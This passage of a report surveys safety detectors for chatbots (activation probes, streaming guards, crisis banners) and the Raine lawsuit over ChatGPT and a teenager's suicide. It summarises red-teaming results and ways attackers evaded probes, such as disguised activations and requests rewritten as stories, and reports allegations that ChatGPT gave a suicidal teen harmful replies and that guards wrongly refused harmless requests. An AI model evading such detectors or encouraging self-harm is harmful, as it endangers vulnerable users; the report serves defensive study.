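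Attackers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours making about 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues report a failure rate of about 5 per million attempts, the lowest of any system they tested. But the two earlier exchange systems failed about 9 times per million. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between one and two failures, so the result doesn't establish that the new system is stronger. It does suggest that Anthropic greatly reduced the system's computing needs without an obvious loss of protection.

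The failure to find a universal attack also depends on who searched for one. Experts outside the bounty programme found attacks that worked across all the questions against the previous cascade, which had no probe, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### Why a short signal disappears in a long input

Anthropic's offline tests cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens. Gemini can accept about a million, and Google DeepMind found that this difference in length can make a probe almost useless. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used 3,175 training examples, nearly all short. The tests included harmful requests placed before, after or between large amounts of ordinary computer code. Harmless inputs of the same type averaged more than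 900,000 tokens.

A plain linear probe averages its score over every token in the input:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

An attention probe uses a weighted average instead, and learns from the training data which tokens should count most. In the version that Kramár and colleagues used, a small neural network first converts each activation $x_j$ into a shorter list $y_j$. Each part of the probe, called a head, then computes

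$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The learned list $q$ determines how much a token counts, and $v$ determines its score. The probe adds up the results from all its heads.

In principle, this should let a few suspicious tokens outweigh many ordinary ones, but a million ordinary tokens can still swamp them. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, every other token scores −1, and the attention probe gives each suspicious token 150 times the weight of an ordinary one:

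| Method | Score in a 200-token input | Score in a 900,000-token input |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.75 | −0.999 |
| Attention-weighted average | 9.8 | −0.91 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

In the long input, both averages are close to −1, the score of a completely harmless input. Taking the maximum preserves the signal, and Kramár and colleagues built a family of probes called MultiMax on this idea. Each head uses only its highest-scoring token, however long the input is.

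The drawback is that every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens were independent, a harmless 200-token input would trigger an alarm about 0.02% of the time, and a 900,000-token input 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues' selected design is a compromise. It calculates an attention-weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens and then takes the highest of those averages. A harmful passage can stand out in a long input, while the neighbouring tokens can moderate an isolated spike. The results follow the arithmetic closely:

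| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum after training | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
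| Selected probe, maximum over ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Another MultiMax probe flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. An ordinary attention probe trained on long inputs worked about as well as the new design and missed 1.3% of long attacks, but using long inputs made training 22 times as expensive.

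The selected probe missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become malicious over several messages. The two probes that caught nearly all of these attacks also flagged at least 70% of the harmless conversations about security, so they hardly distinguished between the two. One reason may be that the training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks.

The linear probe with a running average resembles Anthropic's, but its poor results don't directly apply to Anthropic's probe. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on plain averages and added the running average after training, whereas Anthropic's learns from windowed scores. Their probe also read only a single layer, and they tested it only on users' inputs, not on replies in progress.

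When choosing the threshold, the researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half the weight of a missed attack. These weights reflect a value judgement that the developer of a self-harm probe would have to make differently, because treating conversations about suicide like those security questions would tolerate many false alarms among people who discuss it for legitimate reasons.

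Google's cascade also routes cases differently from Anthropic's. In Google's, the probe alone decides cases that score above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and Gemini reads only those in between. With Gemini reading fewer than one input in ten, the cascade had a lower estimated error than either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. In Anthropic's version, the highest-scoring cases also go to the second model. That seems safer for self-harm, where a grieving user's message might well score among the highest.

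### How probes compare with text classifiers

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four probes on Qwen2.5-32B with two text classifiers, using the same harmful and safe replies. The text classifiers were somewhat more accurate on complete replies. Qwen3Guard, the stronger classifier, ranked a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen safe one 99.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the best probe. But Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as a probe that averages over a moving window.

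Guan and colleagues found a larger difference when they set actual thresholds, each chosen to give a false positive rate of 5% on a separate set of replies. On the test replies, Qwen3Guard's false positive rate was 5.6%, but the probe with the best ranking had a rate of 19.0%, almost four times what a developer would have expected from the separate set.

The moving-window probe did better when the detectors scored replies as the model wrote them. It caught 91.3% of harmful replies and flagged 1.7% of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and flagged 5.8%. Probes that use a window did well in both this study and Google's, even though the two studies covered different subjects and models.

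Guan and colleagues also tested whether a probe could make up for safety training that a chatbot had lost. After further training on harmless instructions, a 14-billion-parameter model complied with 50.0% of harmful requests under two jailbreaks. Blocking the replies that the probe flagged reduced this to 4.2% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe read the activations of the separate 32-billion-parameter model, so this protection required running a second, larger model. The result shows that a probe can remain useful after the chatbot it guards has changed.

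Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's text much more easily than its activations, but the evidence is mixed. Guan and colleagues cite research in which attackers disguised harmful activations and got past the detectors reading them. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini rewrite cyberattack requests as natural-sounding stories. The probe they selected missed 42% of the rewritten requests, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when it read the text.

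Accuracy also drops sharply when false alarms have to be rare. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which a bad reply could do serious harm. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of them and the best text classifier caught 55%. The paper concludes that neither should act alone where a false alarm directly affects users, and suggests using probes as a first filter.

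A probe trained entirely on synthetic conversations also improved noticeably after further training on just 32 examples from the setting where it would be used. This might be especially useful to mental health services, which often have little data they can share.

### Probes tested on self-harm

Anthropic's red-teaming covered only weapons and Google's main study covered only hacking, so neither measures how well a probe detects suicidal thoughts or replies that encourage self-harm. The detector that triggers the helpline banners on Claude.ai is probably a text classifier, since Anthropic says it scans the content of conversations.

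Self-harm probes have been studied much less. McKenzie and colleagues included 540 mental health examples in their tests, but GPT-4o had labelled them as high or low stakes, not by suicide risk. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) trained probes on activations from mental health conversations, but these were meant to predict the type of reply the model had given.

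*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) tested a probe on AEGIS 2.0, a collection of prompts about 12 kinds of harm, including self-harm. The public version leaves out some sensitive prompts, which the researchers restored from a dataset of posts about suicide. Their probe is a small neural network that reads only the last token's activation in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It flagged 81.4% of the harmful prompts, and 85.8% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score of 83.5% was slightly above the 81.9% published for WildGuard, a text classifier with more than 500 times as many parameters. The paper gives no separate result for self-harm, so the probe could be much better or worse on those prompts than on the rest.

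Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) ran the most direct test in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*. They trained linear probes on four small open models to distinguish social media posts about self-harm from other posts. On one dataset, a probe ranked a random self-harm post above a random control post 92% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. On the other dataset, which contains more figurative language, the figure was 70% to 82%.

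The probes made errors similar to those of text classifiers. They missed posts that used metaphors or referred to popular culture, and wrongly flagged mental health campaigns, content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis. Access to a model's activations evidently didn't remove the difficulty of telling whether a writer was in danger or only discussing it, at least in models this small.

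Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also found that the direction associated with self-harm changed greatly from layer to layer. Directions from the first and last thirds of a model had an average cosine similarity of 0.14 to 0.38, so a probe trained on an early layer would probably fail on a late one. The most accurate probes used the last few layers. In Gemma-3-4B, the signal was spread across many directions. A trained probe could combine them, but the difference between average activations separated the posts less clearly than in the other models.

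These tests used datasets of 400 and 600 posts, half of them about self-harm, and none of the posts came from a conversation with a chatbot. A general chatbot needs a false positive rate below about one in 2,000, and these datasets are too small to show whether a probe would reach it. A probe that raised no false alarms on 300 harmless posts could still have a false positive rate of 1%. A developer would need to test about 6,000 harmless messages without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 2,000.

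## Checking a reply while it is being written

Streaming moderation means judging a reply piece by piece while the model writes it, so that the software can stop it partway. The main difficulty is that an unfinished reply is often ambiguous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. If the guard, a separate model that checks the reply, flags it at this point, it may cut off a harmless answer, but if it waits for the next sentence, the instructions may already be on the screen.

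Supportive replies have the same problem. The opening "It makes sense that you're exhausted" could lead to a question about the person's safety, or to agreement that there is no point in going on.

### How much text gets out before the cut

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, and a guard checks the reply after every 32 tokens and takes 0.2 seconds. If the harmful text starts with the first token of a chunk, the user sees all 32 tokens before the check begins and another 10 while it runs:

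$$32 + 50 \times 0.2 = 42$$

That is about 30 words, or two short sentences. If the first check misses the harm and the next one catches it, the total rises to 74 tokens.

A hold-back buffer removes this exposure by keeping each chunk hidden until it has passed the check. The cost depends on whether the model keeps writing in the meantime. For a reply of 320 tokens:

| Arrangement | First text appears after | Reply is complete after | Harmful tokens shown before a cut |
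|---|---|---|---|
| Show text at once, then check it | 0.02 s | 6.4 s | up to 42 |
| Hold each chunk, keep writing during checks | 0.84 s | 6.6 s | 0 |
| Hold each chunk, pause during checks | 0.84 s | 8.4 s | 0 |
| Hold the whole reply | 6.6 s | 6.6 s | 0 |

The zeros depend on the guard recognizing the harm in the chunk where it starts. A buffer can't stop harm that the guard misses or recognizes only after releasing the chunk.

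Developers sometimes show text to the user before checking it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, a guide to its software for adding safety checks to chatbots, describes checking text either before or after it is shown. NVIDIA says the software shows text first by default, then checks it in chunks of 200 tokens. At the speeds in the guide's example, up to 210 harmful tokens could appear before the reply is stopped.

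Frequent checks can also require a lot of computation. A guard that rereads the reply so far every 32 tokens processes 1,760 tokens to check a 320-token reply. Most streaming guards process each new token once and reuse their earlier calculations.

### Learning where the harm starts

Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on unfinished text. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete replies. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless replies when given the full text, and 36.8% of the same replies when run token by token.

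FineHarm is a set of about 29,000 requests and replies with a label for every token, built to train a guard for partial text. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. The researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful, and the other words, such as prepositions, as harmless.

Their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns to score both the individual tokens and the whole reply. An extra penalty keeps the two consistent, because a harmful reply should contain at least one harmful token:

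$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{reply}} + c_{\text{reply}}\, c_{\text{max}}\right)$$

Here $c_{\text{reply}}$ is the score for the whole reply and $c_{\text{max}}$ is the highest token score. If the reply scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If one token scores 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. The token scores therefore partly reflect how replies tend to end.

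In use, the guard stops a reply once $k$ tokens have scored above a threshold, without using the whole-reply score. When Li and colleagues raised $k$ from 1 to 10, the share of stopped replies that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful replies that the guard caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a small $k$ for children's services and a larger one for customer support.

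The largest version missed 2.8% of harmful replies and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, it needed the first 18% of a harmful reply to detect it. But harmful replies in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. That is a lot to leave on the screen of someone in distress, even if only some of those words are harmful.

The labels also suit some harms better than others. A sentence that urges someone towards a "release" uses ordinary nouns and verbs, and labelling them as harmful could train the guard to flag the same words in a poem or a condolence message. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may miss meanings that depend on context.

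Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, used a different method to find where a reply becomes harmful. They cut off each harmful training reply at successive tokens and had several models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a large language model then judged only the text up to that token. The first token to fail both tests became the boundary, and that token and every one after it were labelled harmful. The second test was necessary because models sometimes continue an innocent opening in a harmful way.

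The streaming version of Qwen3Guard raises an alarm when two tokens in a row look unsafe, so a single odd token can't stop a reply. Its F1 scores are about two points lower than those of the version that reads complete replies. People marked the first harmful sentence in 813 replies, and the guard's first alarm fell within that sentence 86% of the time. In one published example, the reply to a question about self-harm opens with a general factual sentence and becomes harmful in the second.

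The guard was slower on text that included a model's written reasoning, where it caught the harm within 128 tokens in about two-thirds of 569 cases.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues also connected the guard to a system that holds back 40 tokens. After an alarm, the system discards the unsafe text and lets the model try again, up to five times. On adversarial requests, this raised a small Qwen model's share of safe replies from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users would have waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

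### Predicting where a reply is heading

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to forecast harm instead of looking for the point where it begins. For a request $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of a reply, $y_{\leq t}$, the training target is the average harmfulness of $M$ possible continuations:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O\left(x,\; y_{\leq t} + \tilde{y}^{(m)}\right)$$

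Here $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ is one continuation, and $O$ is a score between 0 and 1 from a classifier that reads the completed reply. Kavumba and colleagues had four language models write four continuations each. If 12 of the 16 were fully harmful and the rest harmless, the target would be 0.75, even if the text so far contained nothing objectionable.

The training examples came from four public safety datasets. StreamGuard uses the same two-token rule as Qwen3Guard, so the two are fairly easy to compare. On Qwen's 813 harmful replies, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard. StreamGuard missed 4.9% altogether, and Qwen3Guard missed 7.9%. Both guards wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the harmless replies in a separate test, XSTest.

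The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the 16 scores. With the highest score instead of the average, the guard caught 95.1% of harmful replies in time but flagged 6.8% of harmless ones. With the lowest, it caught 82.5% and flagged 4.1%. Using the highest score means a reply counts as dangerous if any continuation is, which is a very cautious standard for a conversation about suicide.

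### Releasing one checked sentence at a time

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning to judge reliably. Its guard checks the reply at the end of each sentence. During each check, the model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer, and the user sees only sentences that have passed.

The training set, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 complete and partial conversations. Yu and colleagues cut replies off at sentence boundaries, more often near the first harmful sentence, and labelled each partial reply as safe, uncertain or unsafe. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, a guard trained only on complete replies caught 61.3% of harmful replies within two sentences. Training on partial replies as well raised this to 88.7%.

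Across five test sets, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point. Large general-purpose models did no better. On BeaverTails, one of the five sets, GPT-5.5 caught 77.9% of harmful replies within two sentences and flagged 24.6% of safe ones, while SentGuard caught 83.5% and flagged 7.9%.

The buffer adds very little delay. Yu and colleagues calculated it for a typical reply of 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds in total, while checking as the model writes adds only the 36 milliseconds for the last check. The delay grows if the model finishes a piece before the guard has checked the previous one, but at 320 tokens a second it was about 103 milliseconds. The user also waits for the first piece, which takes about a quarter of a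 second to write and check at 50 tokens a second.

### Taking a second look after an alarm

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction to check whether an alarm was justified. A fast guard, based on the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard, scores every token. When it raises an alarm, a second copy of the model with a trained adapter summarises what the reply will probably say next, reasons about the reply as a whole and gives its own verdict. The software stops the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

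To train the second step, Wang and colleagues cut replies off at random points and had GPT-4o write a summary of the likely continuation, along with reasoning about its safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each summary with the real continuation, and the researchers discarded poor matches.

They also used this material to improve the fast guard, but only the part of it that helped with detection. Training changes a model's parameters along a direction called a gradient. If $g_r$ is the gradient from the reasoning examples and $g_s$ the one from ordinary detection examples, the fast guard learns from $g_s$ plus

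$$g_{\text{shared}} = \frac{g_r \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s$$

With $g_r = (3, 4)$ and $g_s = (1, 0)$, the shared part is $(3, 0)$. The remaining $(0, 4)$ goes to the reasoning adapter.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o as the chatbot, using four kinds of jailbreak and four sets of harmless but sensitive requests:

| Guard | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
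|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3Guard, unmodified | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| FreoStream without the second look | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| FreoStream without the improved fast guard | 17.1% | 7.1% |

The second check eliminated about three-quarters of the wrongful refusals. It couldn't catch any more harm, because it runs only after an alarm and can only cancel that alarm. The improvement against jailbreaks came from the fast guard.

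The chatbot also keeps writing during the second look. At 50 tokens a second, another 100 tokens could appear if the look took two seconds, unless the app held them back. Wang and colleagues measured attack success, over-refusal and total running time, so their results don't show how much harmful text a user would see.

### Comparing the guards

The published results look similar at first, but each guard's developers defined success differently:

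| Guard | Harm caught in time | Harm missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | over 80% within the first 30% of the reply | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3Guard streaming, 8B | 89.9% by the end of the first harmful sentence | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| SentGuard, 4B | 90.5% within the first two sentences of the reply | 2.6% not caught within six sentences | 7.4% |
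| FreoStream, 0.6B | not measured | 12.5% of jailbreaks succeeded | 7.2% |

Only the rows for Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard are directly comparable. The Streaming Content Monitor's test replies came from the same collection as its training data, which usually raises a classifier's scores. FreoStream was tested on deliberate attacks, and its figures also depend on how often GPT-4o itself refused.

SentGuard's measure counts sentences from the start of the reply, not from the first harmful sentence. If a reply turned harmful in its fifth sentence and the guard stopped it there, the user would see nothing harmful, but this would count as a failure to detect harm within two sentences. An alarm in the first sentence, before anything harmful had appeared, would count as a success.

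The choice of test set matters at least as much as the choice of guard. When Yu and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard on their five test sets, the share of harmful replies it caught within two sentences ranged from 37% on StreamSafe to 92% on Safe-RLHF. It averaged 70%, with 9.3% false stops. SentGuard did better on both measures, and it still led in early detection without StreamSafe, which SentGuard's developers built.

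All these tests combine many kinds of harm, so the table has no rate for self-harm alone. The rates of false stops would also be hard to accept in a chatbot. They would probably be lower in everyday use, where fewer replies are borderline, but borderline replies would still be more common in conversations about suicide than in most others.

### Can a guard recognize a harmful reply early?

Forecasting relies on harmful replies following a recognisable path before any harmful content appears. StreamGuard's results give this some support. Kavumba and colleagues also trained a version on a Qwen3 model of the same size as the smallest Qwen3Guard. It missed 4.7% of harmful replies, compared with 9.6% for Qwen3Guard, at almost the same false positive rate. The training data differed, though, so forecasting may not explain the whole improvement.

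The timing test is also a weak test of foresight. In 91% of the 813 replies, the first sentence is already harmful, so a guard could get a high score by recognizing a dangerous request and raising the alarm at once.

Lenin and colleagues found that a guard can learn to do this. They trained a streaming guard on 478,532 replies, and about 98% of the harmful ones were harmful from the first token. They then tested it on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

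The guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It flagged both replies in 45.8% of them and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful reply, the alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began, because the guard was mostly reacting to the request, which was the same for both replies.

This shortcut would be especially damaging in conversations about self-harm. A guard that had learned it might cut off a supportive reply after the first few words because the user had mentioned suicide.

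When Lenin and colleagues added safe examples by relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as safe, false positives fell by half, but the guard caught 17 percentage points less harm. Training on pairs, with a safe and a harmful reply to the same request, worked better. About half of the harmful replies in these pairs began with a safe passage. The researchers then averaged the parameters of the original and retrained guards. Average F1 on six public tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, although the final guard still missed 19.5% of harmful replies and flagged 14.3% of safe ones.

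Averaging made the guard somewhat worse at detecting when a reply turned harmful partway through. In an earlier round of the work, using the retrained guard alone instead of the averaged one raised detection of these changes from 47.6% to 72.6%, but lowered average F1 from 81.0 to 76.3. A developer choosing by F1 alone would therefore have picked the averaged guard, despite its lower detection rate.

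Forecasts also depend on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard caught 93.8% of harmful replies in time when Kavumba and colleagues used only a Llama model to write them, but 85.9% when they used only a Qwen model. A forecast made with poorly safeguarded models could also overstate the risk for a chatbot that usually returns to a safe reply after a risky start.

Even a perfectly accurate forecast leads to false stops. If 70% of the likely continuations of a sentence are harmful, stopping there also cuts off the harmless 30%. Anthropic designed its weighted loss for probes to account for the same ambiguity in early text.

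A buffer reduces the guard's need to predict. If the app holds back a sentence, the guard can judge it once it is complete, and the user sees none of it if the guard raises the alarm. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most severe harms, because any guard without one, including theirs, lets through whatever the model writes between the start of the harm and the alarm.

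## What happens after the alarm

A detector only produces a score, so it protects people only if the app acts on that score. Companies have set up very different responses to similar alarms.

### From a banner to a paused chat

The helpline banner on Claude.ai is one of the mildest actions. It directs users to phone, text or chat services in their region, which Anthropic finds through ThroughLine, an organisation that maintains a worldwide helpline directory. According to Anthropic's published crisis protocol, the banner can also appear when a user asks how to help someone else in distress.

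Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says users can dismiss the banner and that their choice does not affect their account. Claude may also offer a safety plan, which is a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Users can make one anonymously in about five minutes with a tool from the nonprofit Koko. Anthropic accepts some false alarms because it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who could use it.

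Once the banner has appeared, it will not appear again for about two hours. Someone who spends that time discussing a sad novel therefore sees it only once, however many messages the detector flags. But if the same person mentioned their own suicidal thoughts an hour after that false alarm, no new banner would appear, and any referral would have to come from Claude's reply.

ChatGPT gives helpline details too, but OpenAI also automatically blocks some harmful replies, including images of self-harm for all users. Anthropic can cut off replies about other dangers, such as weapons, but its crisis protocol describes only a banner for self-harm alarms. Preventing harmful replies about self-harm on Claude.ai therefore seems to depend mainly on the model's training.

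Developers have to decide what to show in place of a blocked reply. Saltz and Leibowicz compared companies' public policies as of February 2026 and found that Google's Gemini shows crisis resources in response to a prompt with a high probability of self-harm or suicide, and doesn't continue the conversation. Meta provides a classifier and lets companies that build on its Llama models choose whether to block replies, show a banner or do neither.

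The replacement text also varies. In one example, a chatbot responded with sympathy, a list of helplines and a suggestion to talk to someone the user trusts. A different chatbot refused the request in one sentence and gave a web address in a second.

Switching to another model keeps the conversation going. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sent parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. For users who had selected a faster model or left the choice to ChatGPT, OpenAI planned to use GPT-5 Instant instead, so help would arrive sooner. A false alarm does the user very little harm, but the protection depends on how well the second model replies.

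### When an alarm reaches a person

OpenAI employs trained reviewers to read flagged conversations, and what happens next depends on who is in danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company bans users who plan violence and notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to others. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred such cases to the police or connected users in crisis directly to a human helper.

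A teenager's account can be linked to a parent's. If OpenAI's detectors and reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent by email, text message and phone notification. Parents can't read the conversation, and they receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. OpenAI's 2025 document also mentions sharing such information with emergency responders.

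OpenAI plans to let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user might need support. It announced this in February 2026 and in April still described it as coming soon.

Reviewing every possible crisis would take thousands of reviewers. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, that is about 1.35 million people. Spending five minutes on each would take 112,500 hours a week, or the full-time work of about 2,800 reviewers, not counting false alarms.

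Pausing the chat is less common. According to Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), when the company's chatbot, Pi, detects suicidal thoughts, it acknowledges the user's distress and refers them to local crisis services. It also interrupts conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm, and sometimes pauses the chat so that the user takes a break. Inflection AI doesn't say how long a pause lasts or what triggers one.

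### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected his crisis hundreds of times but never stopped a conversation.

The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. According to the complaint, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and 181 of the flagged messages scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. If those figures are right, a circuit breaker would have acted 181 times with a threshold of 50% and 23 times with a threshold of 90%.

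The published count doesn't separate Adam's messages, which might have called for an offer of help, from ChatGPT's replies, which OpenAI could have blocked. That makes it harder to judge what OpenAI should have done.

The family also alleges that detection failed on the day Adam died, when the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although months of earlier conversation made its meaning clear. No threshold would have flagged that score, but a detector that evaluated the image together with the conversation might have caught the risk.

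The lawyers point out that OpenAI has advertised up to 99.8% accuracy for its self-harm detection. Accuracy is a poor measure here because risky messages are so rare that a detector which never raised an alarm would be right about 99.95% of the time.

The family compares self-harm with copyright to show that OpenAI could have intervened. ChatGPT refuses to reproduce the full text of a copyrighted book, and it once refused Adam's request for an image because the request broke its content policy. These refusals are good evidence that OpenAI could block a single reply, but weaker evidence that it could end conversations, because a user can keep typing after either one.

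Part of the dispute concerns OpenAI's rule that ChatGPT should never "change or quit the conversation" when a user discusses suicide. According to the family, ChatGPT's original instructions told it to refuse outright, and OpenAI replaced them in May 2024 to keep users engaged. The complaint also says that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. The family says that requiring ChatGPT to stay in the conversation without reinforcing self-harm is an "unresolvable contradiction."

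A chatbot can do both in principle, but the model has to balance them correctly in every reply. If it fails, only a separate safeguard can stop the harmful text.

OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said that Adam had told ChatGPT his recurring suicidal thoughts dated back to several years before he first used it, and that his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death.

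OpenAI further argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Lawler (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* that the company cited terms of use that prohibit bypassing its protections, using ChatGPT for self-harm, or using it as a teenager without a parent's consent. It also invoked Section 230, a US law that broadly protects online services from liability for content that others provide. ChatGPT generates its own replies, so this protection less clearly applies to them than to a forum post.

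OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted the conversations selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. One of the family's lawyers told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability, because ChatGPT had given Adam instructions and was the last thing he talked to.

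The central claims of both sides could be true. ChatGPT may have recommended help more than 100 times and also given harmful replies that nothing interrupted. The referrals would be evidence that one safeguard worked repeatedly, but they wouldn't excuse the failure of another. We can't tell from the number of alarms whether interrupting the replies would have saved Adam's life.

The parents want the court to order changes as well as award damages. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that their demands included age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations in which a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the suit.

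### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case. Coordination brings the cases before one judge but doesn't decide who is right.

Early in the year, an article by lawyers on Mondaq noted that the Raine court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described OpenAI's legal responsibility as still unresolved.

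More suits followed in 2026. In June, CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported on a mother who blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death, and Florida sued OpenAI the same month. Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. That could make the company's descriptions of its safeguards important evidence.

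One of the October suits describes a different failure from the one in the Raine case. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A self-harm classifier might not flag such a conversation, and if it didn't, a stronger action after the alarm would have made no difference.

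### What the law requires

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and exempts narrower systems such as customer service bots. Operators must have a prevention protocol that refers at-risk users to crisis services, and they must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

The law doesn't require an operator to end the conversation, alert a relative or have a person review the case. An operator can satisfy the referral requirement by showing a helpline banner, but a banner doesn't prevent a harmful reply, so the protocol needs a separate measure to do that. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This figure will be hard to interpret because a high number could mean that many users are at risk or that the detector raises many false alarms.

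New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by AI, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Neither of these two laws sets out what a general chatbot must do after an alarm.

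Inflection AI wrote its protocol to comply with the California law. Its contents differ from Anthropic's in several ways:

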